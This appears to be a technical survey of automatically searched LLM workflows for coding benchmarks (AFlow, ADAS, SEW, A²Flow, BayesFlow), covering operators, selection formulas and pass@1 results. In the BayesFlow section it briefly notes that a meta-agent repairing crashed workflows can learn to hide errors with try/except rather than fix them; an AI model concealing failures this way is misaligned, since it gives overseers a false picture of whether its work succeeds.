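# Automatically generated LLM workflows for coding tasks: how they are searched for, scored, and where they fail

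## What a generated workflow is and how coding benchmarks grade it

A large language model (LLM) can turn a short description of a Python function into code in a single call. The code is often wrong, so developers wrap the call in a small program that runs the draft, asks for a repair or picks the best of several attempts. Such a program is called a *workflow*, and it fixes the order and conditions of several model calls and tool runs. For some years people mostly wrote workflows by hand. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) proposed that a language model write them instead, with a search algorithm exploring possible systems and an evaluation function scoring each one. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar search to two coding benchmarks, and later coding systems have reused its building blocks.

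### From one call to a workflow

One problem in HumanEval, a set of small Python exercises that OpenAI released in 2021, is to write a function that takes a non-empty list of integers and returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions. The docstring (the description inside the function) includes a few examples, such as `[5, 8, 7, 1]`, which should yield 12. In a single-call approach, a program sends this text to the model once and accepts whatever code comes back. This worked with probability 0.17 for the 12-billion-parameter Codex model tested in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021).

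There is an easy way to go wrong here. Python counts positions from 0, so 5 and 7 are in even positions and the answer is 12. Code that counts from 1 looks at 8 and 1 instead, and returns 1. Running the docstring example exposes the mistake at once, and the smallest useful workflow does little more than that:

```python
async def solve(problem, entry_point):
    draft = await write_code(problem, entry_point)    # model call
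    failure = run_visible_tests(draft, entry_point)   # plain Python, no model
    if failure is None:
        return draft
    return await repair(problem, draft, failure)      # second call, only if needed
```

Here `entry_point` is the name of the function the tests call. The model that answers both calls is the *worker*, also called the "executor" in some papers. The docstring examples serve as *visible tests*, which the workflow may read or run while it solves the problem. *Hidden tests* are used only afterwards, to grade the answer. The test run returns *execution feedback*, and the last line is a *refine step*, a call that prompts the worker to repair a solution.

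How much can the second call add? Let p be the chance that the first draft is right, d the share of wrong drafts that the visible tests catch, and r the share of caught drafts that the repair fixes. If the visible tests are themselves correct, a right draft always passes them and goes out untouched, so the workflow succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) · d · r

which can't be lower than p. Suppose p is 0.87, roughly what GPT-4o-mini managed on HumanEval in one call in 2024, and suppose (purely for illustration) that d and r are both one half. The workflow then reaches about 0.90. The formula also shows where the gain runs out. A worker that is nearly always right leaves almost nothing to repair, and a wrong draft that slips past the visible tests gets no second call.

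The `if` matters because rewriting may spoil an answer that was already right. *FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single call with Self-Refine, a method in which the worker criticises and rewrites its own answer without running it. With OpenAI's o1-mini as the worker in both, Self-Refine scored slightly lower on all three benchmarks (94.74% against 95.42% on HumanEval, for instance). The gaps are a point or less, which is too small to rely on, but their direction fits this explanation.

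A programmer could write the five lines above in a minute. When a language model writes or edits them, that model is called the *meta-agent*. Its designers usually give it *operators*, which are ready-made building blocks with names like Generate, Test, Revise or Ensemble, and it connects these rather than starting from bare model calls.

A workflow's control flow is fixed before the worker's first call. Test results determine which branch runs, but the program already contains the branches and the retry limit. In an autonomous agent, the model chooses what to do after every result, whether that is opening another file, running something or stopping. A workflow's code therefore shows the maximum number of calls it can make, and the example above makes one or two. Zhang and colleagues think workflows are easier to automate because they can draw on existing human know-how and improve by iteration,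 whereas agents need actions and decision patterns designed for their environment. That seems right for short functions, but less obviously right for jobs where nobody can list the branches in advance.

Papers on generated workflows use terms inconsistently, so it helps to translate them before comparing claims. Hu and colleagues call the whole generated program an "agent". Gao and colleagues call it a "multi-agent system", meaning several agents that operate under a workflow. Zhang and colleagues call it an "agentic workflow" and call the meta-agent an "optimizer".

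### Why most methods write workflows as code

Zhang and colleagues describe a workflow as a set of nodes connected by edges. Each node is one model call with four settings: the model, the prompt, the temperature (how random the output is) and the output format. The edges determine when each node runs and what input it gets. Given a task T and a scoring function G, the aim is to find the workflow W that maximizes G(W, T).

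The edges of a workflow can be written as a graph, a neural network, or code. Some earlier systems used graphs, but the usual kind, a directed graph without cycles, cannot express "try again until the tests pass, at most three times", because that is a cycle with a condition on it. Zhang and colleagues note that graphs need elaborate extensions, such as business process notations, before they handle conditions and parallel steps naturally. A neural network can adapt the connections between nodes but gives little precise control over what executes. In Python, a retry is a `for` loop, a condition is an `if`, and parallel calls take one library function, `asyncio.gather`.

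Hu and colleagues add several arguments for representing workflows as code. A general programming language can in theory express any system, including its prompts and tool use. People can read and debug the result. A search over code can build on existing open-source frameworks. Language models have also seen a great deal of code, so a meta-agent is already good at writing Python, but not at writing a graph notation invented for one paper.

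The last of these is probably the strongest. The argument from expressive power is weaker than it sounds, because a search space can contain every possible workflow and a search of thirty attempts can still miss the good ones. Zhang and colleagues ran the method of Hu and colleagues for thirty rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the worker, and the workflow it found solved 82.4% of HumanEval and 53.4% of a second benchmark, MBPP. One plain call to the same worker solved 87.0% and 71.8%. Zhang and colleagues were testing a competing method, but Gao and colleagues, who report higher scores for it, also found that it did worse than a single call. AFlow also writes its workflows in code and did much better, which suggests that the difference lies in the search procedure and the operators.

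Generated code can also contain a misspelled variable or a call to an operator with the wrong arguments, and the error may surface only when the program runs. With a restricted graph notation, a checker can reject a malformed workflow before any model is called. To handle such errors in code, Hu and colleagues let their meta-agent correct a crashing design up to five times. Gao and colleagues found that open-source models often produced faulty workflows when asked to write them with no starting example.

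### AFlow's template and its operators

AFlow narrows the problem by handing the meta-agent a half-finished Python class. Stripped down, it looks like this:

```python
class Workflow:
    def __init__(self, name, llm_config, dataset):
        ...    # set up the worker and the operators

    async def __call__(self, problem, entry_point):
        ...    # the meta-agent writes this body
```

The call function takes in one problem and returns one solution. Hu and colleagues use almost the same arrangement, with a function named `forward` inside a framework of under a hundred lines. In AFlow, the meta-agent may change the body of the call function and its prompts, while the model, temperature and output format stay fixed. In EvoAgentX's *AFlow Optimizer Tutorial*, which documents an open-source reimplementation, the search begins from a call function that makes a single request for code, with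 a prompt that asks only for functional and correct Python, and the meta-agent adds everything else in the finished workflow.

The tutorial's configuration allows four operators for HumanEval and MBPP: Custom, CustomCodeGenerate, ScEnsemble and Test. The original AFlow listing also contains Review and Revise, and Gao and colleagues include both in their operator set for code.

| Operator | What goes in | What comes out | Worker calls |
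|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | any text, plus an instruction | free text | 1 |
| CustomCodeGenerate | the problem, the function name, an instruction | code | 1 |
| ScEnsemble | a list of candidate solutions, the problem | one of the candidates, unchanged | 1 |
| Test | the problem, a solution, the function name | true or false, and a solution | 0 to 3 |
| Review | the problem, a solution | an assessment of the solution | 1 |
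| Revise | the problem, a solution, feedback | a rewritten solution | 1 |

The meta-agent writes the instructions for the two Custom operators. The others have built-in prompts, which AFlow forbids the meta-agent to replace. Custom is general-purpose, so a planning step, a code review or a request for extra test cases can all be Custom calls with different instructions. ScEnsemble performs an *ensemble step*. It labels the candidates A, B, C and so on, shows them to the worker together with the problem, and gets back the letter of one candidate. The worker chooses by reading the code, without running it, and never merges candidates.

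Test is the operator most likely to mislead someone skimming a workflow, because its name suggests a check and it is really a small workflow of its own. In outline:

```python
for _ in range(3):
    failure = run_visible_tests(solution)
    if failure is None:
        return True, solution
    solution = await ask_worker_to_repair(problem, solution, failure)
return run_visible_tests(solution) is None, solution
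```

In the worst case that is three repair calls and four test runs, so the returned solution may be quite different from the original. If the last run fails, the caller receives `False` and the latest rewrite, but no error message. `True` means only that the code passed the visible tests.

The workflow AFlow selected for MBPP, from round fourteen of its search, calls CustomCodeGenerate three times in a loop to produce three drafts, has ScEnsemble choose one, and sends that draft to Test. If Test returns `True`, the workflow returns Test's solution. Otherwise it makes one more Custom call with a prompt for fixing code. This adds up to five or six operator calls per problem, but because Test contains its own loop, the number of worker calls ranges from four to eight. The three drafts don't depend on each other and Python could easily run them in parallel, but the generated code waits for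 each one before requesting the next.

### Three benchmarks and one metric

A benchmark supplies problems and tests, and the usual score is pass@1, the share of problems whose single submitted solution passes every grading test. Chen and colleagues define it as one case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate that chance without too much noise, they draw n samples per problem, with n at least k, count the c samples that pass, and average over problems the quantity

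1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k samples drawn from the n are all wrong. For k = 1 the whole expression reduces to c/n, the plain pass rate.

For a workflow, pass@1 counts each submitted answer as one attempt, even if it took eight calls to produce. Chen and colleagues' results show how much generating more samples can help. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem and an oracle that picked a passing one whenever there was one, it solved 77.5%. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, without access to the tests, solved 44.5%. A workflow that drafts several solutions and runs visible tests is meant to recover part of the gap between one sample and the oracle.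 It also executes code that nobody has reviewed, which is why Chen and colleagues built a sandbox. Anyone using an operator like Test needs a sandbox during solving as well as grading.

HumanEval has 164 problems, each with a function signature, a docstring and an average of 7.7 tests. The list-summing problem above is typical. All the problems were written by hand, because public code repositories already contained solutions to many existing exercises and the models had trained on those repositories. A workflow can see the docstring examples but not the tests. The number and format of the examples vary, so a workflow has more to run on some problems than on others.

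MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is larger and rougher. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had crowdworkers write 974 short tasks, each with a reference solution and three test cases. One task is to write a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. For example, 73 qualifies because 2 × 37 − 1 = 73. In the original setup, the prompt includes the three test cases as Python `assert` statements, and the same three grade the answer, so no tests are hidden. Zhang and colleagues follow an earlier convention and let workflows run only the first test, which leaves at most two hidden tests per problem.

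On MBPP, the visible test can clarify an ambiguous task as well as catch bugs. One task asks for the smallest missing element in a sorted array, but its tests call the function with three arguments (the array and two further numbers), which the description doesn't specify. Austin and colleagues found enough such cases that they checked and edited 426 of the problems by hand. On the 100 tasks that appeared in both versions, their model's score rose from 63% with the original version to 79% with the edited one. Some of a workflow's apparent skill on MBPP may therefore come from seeing a failed `assert` that reveals what the task meant.

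BigCodeBench is closer to everyday programming. According to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), its 1,140 tasks use 723 different function calls from 139 Python libraries, in areas from plotting to networking and cryptography. One task is to generate traffic counts for several vehicle types over a given number of hours, save them to a CSV file and draw a line chart. Each task has 5.6 tests on average, and together the tests exercise about 99% of the branches in the code, according to *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025). The prompts come in a Complete version, which gives a long structured docstring with usage examples, and an Instruct version, which gives a short request in ordinary language. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that models do worse on Instruct. The version also determines whether the prompt contains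 any examples for a workflow to run. The public leaderboard adds a Hard subset of about 150 tasks, so a reported score is hard to interpret without knowing the version and the subset.

BigCodeBench's tests are in principle hidden. However, the workflows that Gao and colleagues print receive a list of test cases as an argument to the call function. The later section on scoring discusses whether those test cases overlap with the grading tests.

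### How much room is left

The table gives pass@1 in percent. The first three rows come from Gao and colleagues. In the third, their trained meta-agent, FlowReasoner, writes the workflows and o1-mini does the coding. The last row, from *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), gives the range across four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Its HumanEval and MBPP figures are for HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests per problem than the originals.

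| Solver | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one call | 88.55 | 71.73 | 56.33 |
| o1-mini, one call | 95.42 | 74.19 | 57.67 |
| o1-mini with FlowReasoner's workflows | 97.26 | 92.15 | 63.53 |
| Four small open models, one call | 34.1–78.0 | 46.0–71.2 | 6.5–23.8 |

Strong models now solve nearly all of HumanEval. Codex solved 28.8% of it in 2021, and by 2025 a single o1-mini call solved over 95%. The 1.84-point gain from FlowReasoner's workflows would be three of the 164 problems. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, which reviews 628 studies and reports new experiments, Kadam (2026) considers both HumanEval and MBPP saturated. HumanEval+ adds an average of 754 tests per problem (*Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), but Kadam finds the strongest models near its maximum score too and thinks its problems have probably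 leaked into training data. When Kadam applied ten techniques for improving code quality to four models, almost all of them lowered the HumanEval+ scores of the two models that started out best, in one case by nearly ten points. On contest problems published after the models' training, no technique changed correctness by more than the statistical noise. The techniques targeted qualities like readability and security, so this isn't a direct test of workflows. But the formula above suggests that workflows could also lower scores when p is close to 1 and the extra steps rewrite answers without a reliable test.

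MBPP scores are harder to interpret. In Gao and colleagues' runs, one o1-mini call solved only 74% of the tasks, so the benchmark hardly looks saturated, and workflows raised that score by 18 points. Ambiguous task statements probably caused some of the single call's failures, so its score may be a poor measure of how much coding ability is missing. MBPP+ repairs the statements, keeps 378 tasks and adds about a hundred tests to each, which makes it the better choice for new work.

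BigCodeBench has the most room for improvement. FlowReasoner's workflows scored about six points higher there than a single model call but still failed more than a third of the tasks. These results used o1-mini, which is an old model by the end of 2026, and today's strongest models probably score much higher.

Small workers score lower on all three. The best of the four open models in the last row passes under a quarter of BigCodeBench. Even on plain HumanEval, the easiest of the benchmarks, *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports 76.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without instruction training, and 80.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version. A workflow that raises such a worker's score by several points may add nothing to a frontier model, so a claimed gain should be reported with the worker used.

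### One workflow per benchmark, or one per problem

A meta-agent can write a single workflow for all the problems in a benchmark or a new one for each problem. Gao and colleagues call these approaches task-level and query-level. AFlow is task-level. It searches once, compares candidates on a *validation set* containing a fifth of the problems, and runs the winner unchanged on the rest. The search takes a lot of compute but happens only once, and it produces one program that a person can read. However, a one-line string exercise goes through the same drafts and votes as a hard task. FlowReasoner is query-level, and its published workflows vary with the problem, from a short one for splitting a string into words on HumanEval to nested retry loops for a traffic task on BigCodeBench. But the meta-agent has to run for every problem, and a single problem has no validation set for comparing candidates.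 Gao and colleagues use execution feedback from test cases instead, which is why they restrict themselves to code.

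## Searching for one workflow that serves a whole benchmark

A search for a shared workflow runs in a loop. The meta-agent proposes a program, the worker runs it on the validation problems, and the search stores the program with its score. A rule then determines which stored program the meta-agent builds on next.

```python
history = [(start, evaluate(start, validation))]
for _ in range(max_rounds):
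    parent = choose(history)
    child = meta_agent(parent, history)     # writes or edits a workflow
    history.append((child, evaluate(child, validation)))
return best(history)
```

Here `evaluate` returns the share of validation problems that the workflow solves. The loop doesn't train any model, and only the text in the meta-agent's prompt changes from round to round. The methods below therefore differ mostly in what `choose` does and in how much of `history` the meta-agent reads. They all have to pay for running candidates on validation problems, which Hu and colleagues found made up most of their bill, while writing the candidates cost very little.

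### Meta Agent Search: keep everything, ask for something new

Hu and colleagues call their search algorithm Meta Agent Search, but later papers usually call it ADAS, after the title of the original paper. The algorithm adds every design to an *archive* with its score, however low, and has no `choose` step. The meta-agent reads the whole archive before writing the next design.

The archive usually starts with hand-written designs, such as chain-of-thought (the worker reasons step by step before answering) and Self-Refine. In each round, the meta-agent's prompt contains a description of the task, the code of the small framework, the archive and a request for an "interestingly new" design. The meta-agent replies with its reasoning, a name for the design and the code of a `forward` function. It then reviews its design twice. First it compares the design with the archive, looks for bugs and replaces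 the design if it isn't really new. Then it checks the code against a list of common mistakes that the researchers had collected. After these reviews, the worker runs the design on the validation problems. If the code crashes, the meta-agent receives the error message and can try up to five times to fix the code. The search runs for 25 or 30 rounds.

The search keeps weak designs because they may contain a part that a later design can use. Hu and colleagues found some support for this on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The designs had to answer in Python and could run their code on the examples, which makes ARC the closest thing in the paper to a coding benchmark. The best design combined several kinds of feedback on each draft, and its parts had first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, in designs that did not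 score well. With GPT-3.5 as the worker, it solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-written design. However, there were only 60 test puzzles, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The search can work without hand-written starting designs. When Hu and colleagues began with an empty archive instead, it did somewhat worse on reading comprehension, science and general knowledge, but much better on mathematics (67.5% against 53.4%). They suspect that the hand-written designs had narrowed what the meta-agent tried. A later section covers evidence that using an archive of past designs can give worse results than using none.

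Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's poor results on code to its archive. As the archive grows, the prompt fills with complete, largely unrelated programs, distinguished only by their order and score, and the meta-agent has to infer which differences between programs caused which differences in score. They argue that storing whole programs this way leaves the meta-agent exploring endless possibilities instead of looking for the best workflow. This explanation is plausible, and AFlow seems designed to address the problem.

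### AFlow: one edit at a time

AFlow gives the meta-agent one parent workflow and asks for one change to it. The full procedure is as follows.

1. **Split the data.** A random fifth of the benchmark becomes the validation set and the rest the test set. For HumanEval that means 33 and 131 problems.
2. **Keep the informative problems.** The worker runs the blank template five times on the validation set, and the search keeps the problems whose scores vary most between runs.
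3. **Select a parent** from the best workflows so far and the blank one, using the formula in the next subsection.
4. **Edit it.** The meta-agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments) receives the parent's code and prompts, a list of the edits already tried on that parent and whether each one helped, and logs showing what the parent answered and what the right answer was. It returns one modification, which may add an operator, change the control flow or rewrite a prompt.
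5. **Run the child five times** on the validation problems and take the mean and standard deviation.
6. **Store the experience.** The score joins a global list. The edit, marked as a success or a failure, goes into the parent's own record.
7. **Stop** after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top three workflows have not changed for five rounds.

Hu and colleagues had suggested that a meta-agent would do better if it could read detailed logs of each run, and step 4 supplies those logs.

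The second step filters problems by how much the blank template's score on them varies. If the template solves a problem with probability p, the variance of its score is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and zero for problems it always solves or always fails. Dropping the problems it always solves saves money, but the search can then no longer detect an edit that breaks one of them. Dropping the ones it always fails means that a workflow that solves one gets no credit. It is unclear how much the filter did in practice. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, where repeated answers to the same prompt barely differ, and their pseudocode doesn't specify the variance threshold. The scores in their printed log for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, all fit 119 problems run five times each. A fifth of the 617 problems they used is 123, so the filter seems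 to have removed almost nothing there.

Zhang and colleagues describe AFlow as a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to estimate a move's value by playing many games onward from it and averaging the results back up the tree. AFlow resembles this method only loosely, because each node of its tree is a complete workflow with its own score, scores are not averaged up the tree, and the next workflow to edit comes from a flat list of top scorers. The tree serves to group the notes on edits by workflow, so that when the meta-agent returns to a workflow, it gets the results of earlier edits to that workflow without the notes on the others.

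### The selection formula

Suppose the pool contains n workflows, where workflow i has score s_i and the best score is s_max. AFlow picks workflow i as the parent with probability

P(i) = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))

The first term gives every workflow the same chance. The second favours high scores, and α sets how strongly. Subtracting s_max keeps the exponentials at or below 1 without changing the probabilities. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

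For example, a pool might hold the top three workflows, which score 94, 92 and 90, and the blank template, which scores 80. With α = 0.4 and λ = 0.2, the values in the paper's main text, the exponentials are 1, exp(−0.8) = 0.449, exp(−1.6) = 0.202 and exp(−5.6) = 0.004, which add up to 1.655. The best workflow's share is 1/1.655 = 0.604, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.604 = 0.53. The table gives the probabilities of all four workflows, along with two variants.

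| Score | α = 0.4, λ = 0.2 (main text) | α = 0.2, λ = 0.4 (appendix) | Main-text constants, scores as fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.254 |
| 92 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.252 |
| 90 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.251 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.243 |

The appendix swaps the two constants, which makes the search noticeably less greedy. It restarts from the blank template in about one round in nine, compared with one in nineteen under the main text's constants. The main text also always keeps the blank template in the pool, as a way out if the search gets stuck, whereas the appendix samples only from the top three workflows. Without the blank template, the main text's constants give those three selection probabilities of 0.55, 0.28 and 0.16. Anyone reproducing AFlow should state which version they ran.

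The last column shows a mistake that is easier to make and does more damage. The formula assumes scores from 0 to 100. If 94 becomes 0.94 and 80 becomes 0.80, the gap inside the exponential shrinks from 14 to 0.14 and the four probabilities are nearly equal. The search would still run and draw mostly from the top three, so the mistake would be easy to miss, but scores would barely affect which of the three it picked. The log that Zhang and colleagues print stores scores as fractions, so a reimplementation has to multiply them by 100 before applying the formula.

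### What the rounds of a search look like

The MATH log illustrates the search process, although the task isn't coding. The blank template scored 48.7%. In round 2, the meta-agent added an operator that writes and runs Python for the calculations, which raised the score to 52.4%. Round 3 added an ensemble step, which raised it to 52.8%. Round 5 added a more detailed written solution to the set of candidates, which raised it to 55.1%. Rounds 6 to 19 produced nothing better.

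In three of the other rounds, the meta-agent started from the round-2 workflow and proposed practically the same edit, adding an ensemble step that selects the most consistent of several solutions. The resulting workflows scored 52.8%, 47.2% and 52.4%. Much of the gap of more than five points probably comes from details that the description of an edit leaves out, such as the wording of the prompts and which candidates go into the vote. So a record marking "add an ensemble" as a failure can mislead the meta-agent about the idea itself.

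Three other rounds scored exactly zero, almost certainly because the program crashed or returned something the grader could not read. AFlow's published algorithm has no repair step like the one in Meta Agent Search, so a crash uses up one of the twenty rounds. In one case the meta-agent proposed the same idea again four rounds later, in the same words, and it scored 52.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the search can reach any workflow and will find the best one in finite time, because the meta-agent has some non-zero chance of writing any valid modification. This is true, but it is equally true of a program that writes workflows at random, so it is no evidence that twenty rounds are enough.

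Zhang and colleagues ran AFlow on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without any ready-made operators, and it produced a workflow that solves each problem in three ways and then compares the answers. They present this as a spontaneous rediscovery of the ensemble. But the prompt they print for the meta-agent includes advice to consider generating multiple answers and voting among them. If the experiment used that prompt, the meta-agent was following advice, not discovering the method by itself. The scores were also close, at 93.1% without operators, 93.5% with them, and 92.7% for a single call.

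### AFlow's results on code

With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, AFlow's workflow solved 94.7% of the HumanEval test problems, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On MBPP it solved 83.4%, compared with 71.8%. These results are from 2024 and used a model that was cheap even then, so they don't show how much the method would help current models.

On HumanEval, the gain is about ten of the 131 test problems. AFlow solved four more problems than the best hand-designed methods in the comparison, which reached 91.6%. On MBPP, AFlow scored 83.4%, and the best hand-designed method scored 73.6%. None of the hand-designed methods runs code, while AFlow's operators include Test. Some of the ten-point lead on MBPP therefore probably comes from using the benchmark's visible test, which a hand-written workflow could also have used.

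Zhang and colleagues then took workflows found with one worker and ran them with another. The HumanEval workflow found with GPT-4o-mini raised GPT-4o from 93.9% to 96.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 90.8% to 95.4%, with smaller gains for workers that scored higher to begin with. Transfer to GPT-4o-mini was weaker. A workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7% with DeepSeek but 90.8% with GPT-4o-mini, four points below the workflow found using GPT-4o-mini. Workflows are partly fitted to the worker used in the search, so a team that changes models should expect to check the workflow again or repeat the search.

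### SEW: evolving the prompts as well as the structure

AFlow's meta-agent can change structure and prompts in the same edit, so its results don't show which kind of change helps more. *SEW* (Self-Evolving Workflow; Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It has no ready-made operators. A language model drafts a workflow from a one-paragraph description of the benchmark, then rewrites its structure by following a *mutation prompt*, a general instruction for how to vary a text. Mutation prompts come from PromptBreeder, an earlier method for evolving prompts. The model then rewrites each agent's prompt.

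SEW has two operators for this last stage. Direct evolution applies a mutation prompt to the agent's prompt, once or twice. Hyper evolution first generates a new mutation prompt, either from the task description or by rewriting an old one, then applies it. In a test with five randomly chosen mutation prompts on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style problems, direct evolution applied twice reached the highest peak scores, while hyper evolution gave more consistent results.

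In SEW, the prompts mattered more than the structure. In one of its two best workflows, one agent summarises the task and another writes the code. Evolving only the structure of this workflow gave 72.3% on MBPP and 87.2% on HumanEval, and the HumanEval score was exactly what Liu and colleagues measured for a plain chain-of-thought prompt. Evolving the prompts as well raised the scores to 84.1% and 91.0%. PromptBreeder, which evolves only prompts, came within about a point of SEW on both benchmarks, with 83.2% on MBPP and 90.9% on HumanEval. Two agents with good prompts did about as well as much more elaborate programs, which is a reason to expect less from complex control flow.

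SEW's headline scores come from two different workflows. A workflow that writes, reviews and rewrites code scored 92.1% on HumanEval, and the one that summarises the task scored 84.1% on MBPP. Liu and colleagues picked the better of the two for each benchmark, but they don't say whether they used validation or test problems to choose.

They also compared five notations in which a language model could write and edit a workflow. For each, they counted how many mutated workflows were still valid in that notation, and how many went on to output runnable Python code as the answer to a problem.

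| Notation | Valid workflow | Output is runnable Python |
|---|---|---|
| BPMN (an XML format for business processes) | 87.3% | 47.3% |
| CoRE (numbered steps in a fixed pattern) | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Python | 87.3% | 29.1% |
| YAML (a format for configuration files) | 78.2% | 47.3% |
| Pseudo-code | 52.7% | 36.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that CoRE, which writes a workflow as a list of lines such as `Step 2:::Process:::Refine Task:::next::Step 3`, is the best notation for the job. All ten figures are consistent with 55 workflows per notation. If there were 55, then 40 of the 41 valid CoRE workflows produced runnable code, compared with only 16 of the 48 valid Python ones.

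This result probably undercuts the case for writing workflows in Python less than it seems to. In SEW, the notation records which agent follows which, and the workflows are short sequences. AFlow's workflows are executable Python programs, with loops and test calls that would be hard to express as a list of steps. The measure also covers only whether the code runs, and Liu and colleagues don't report pass@1 for each notation. Still, the result shows that a workflow can be valid Python and yet fail to deliver code at the end because one step passed the wrong text to the next.

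### A²Flow: learning the operators

AFlow also relies on a fixed list of operators, which people wrote for each type of task. *A2Flow* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps AFlow's search loop but has a language model produce the operators beforehand, in three stages. First, the model writes a small chain of steps to solve each validation problem. It then groups similar steps across problems and prunes the ones that add little. Finally, it refines the groups three times in each of six parallel lines of reasoning and merges the six results into a short list of general operators. For a household-robot benchmark, the list was Planner, Executor and Validator. At every stage, a Python interpreter runs the generated code and sends any errors back to the model.

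Zhao and colleagues also add an *operator memory*, which gives each operator the outputs of all earlier operators, not just the previous one.

The A²Flow paper reports 92.4% on HumanEval and 85.0% on MBPP with GPT-4o-mini as the worker. For HumanEval, its results table exactly repeats the numbers Zhang and colleagues published for a single LLM call, every hand-designed method and ADAS, but gives AFlow 90.9% where they reported 94.7%. The text describes A²Flow as the best method on every benchmark except HumanEval, which fits the original 94.7% but contradicts the table, where A²Flow scores highest.

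The ablation that Zhao and colleagues ran on MATH also casts doubt on the claim that learned operators beat hand-written ones. The full system, with learned operators and memory, scored 58.5%. AFlow, which has neither, scored 56.2%, and learned operators without memory scored 53.9%. Learned operators therefore beat AFlow only when combined with memory. The ablation did not test AFlow's hand-written operators with memory, which might well have scored highest. There is a further reason for doubt on coding tasks, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because a hand-written operator that runs the tests provides information that another model call cannot, however well the model has abstracted the operator.

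### BayesFlow: sampling instead of optimising

Every method so far looks for the single best scorer. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow*, set out to draw samples from a distribution over workflows in which good ones are more likely. They remark that earlier searches over workflow structure often did no better than random sampling, and they want a method with some theory behind it. Their target is

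q(s) ∝ p(s) · exp(R(s))

where s is a complete workflow, p(s) is the probability that the meta-agent would write it without any feedback, and R(s) is its validation accuracy, between 0 and 1. In Bayesian terms, p is the prior and the accuracy is the evidence.

BayesFlow builds workflows one step at a time rather than sampling complete workflows and reweighting them by exp(R), which may give a few samples most of the weight. It holds N unfinished workflows and has the meta-agent add a step to each. It then asks for several complete versions of each unfinished workflow, runs them on the validation set, and uses their average exp(R) as the unfinished workflow's weight. Finally, it resamples the unfinished workflows in proportion to weight, so better ones tend to be copied and worse ones dropped. For example, if one unfinished workflow has completions that solve 90% and 70% of the problems and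 another has completions that solve 60% and 50%, their weights are 2.24 and 1.74, and the first gets 56% of the next draw.

That is a gentle preference for a gap of 25 points. Since R never exceeds 1, exp(R) ranges only from 1 to about 2.7, and a workflow with 90% accuracy gets just 11% more weight than an equally natural one with 80%. Yuan and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the samples converge to q, and that the average accuracy under q is at least as high as under p. Both results hold, but q isn't very different from p, so the guarantee is modest. (It is the same scale problem as in AFlow's formula, except that here the fractions are deliberate.)

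BayesFlow's practical strength probably comes from its *refiner*, a simplified AFlow. In every round, the refiner repeatedly takes one of the three best complete workflows, has the meta-agent make one consequential edit, scores the result and adds it to the pool. Exact convergence no longer holds with the refiner on, although Yuan and colleagues bound how far the samples can drift. At the end, BayesFlow returns the workflow with the highest validation score from the whole run, so the final step is optimisation again. In the main experiments, each round produces 20 proposals, divided between extensions and refinements. Raising the number of extensions from 5 to 15 changed accuracy by less than two points on all six benchmarks outside coding.

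Two of BayesFlow's design decisions are worth copying, whatever one thinks of its theory. First, it provides only a function that calls the worker and, for code, a function that runs a solution against the visible tests and reports the errors, with no Ensemble or Revise operators. Second, when a generated workflow crashes, the repair prompt forbids the meta-agent from wrapping the fault in `try`/`except`, because it can otherwise learn to hide errors instead of fixing them.

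On MBPP, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the worker, BayesFlow scored 85.0% and AFlow 75.5%. This is the largest gain over AFlow on code that any of these papers reports, but AFlow's score is surprisingly low, eight points below what Zhang and colleagues got with GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker worker. Yuan and colleagues give no HumanEval result.

### Comparing the reported scores

The table shows the four methods' coding results. Each cell lists the HumanEval score, then the MBPP score, in percent.

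| Reported by | Worker | One call | AFlow | The paper's new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 / 71.8 | 94.7 / 83.4 | AFlow itself |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 80.2 / 63.4 | 91.6 / 83.9 | SEW: 92.1 / 84.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 / 71.8 | 90.9 / 83.4 | A²Flow: 92.4 / 85.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – / 75.5 | BayesFlow: – / 85.0 |

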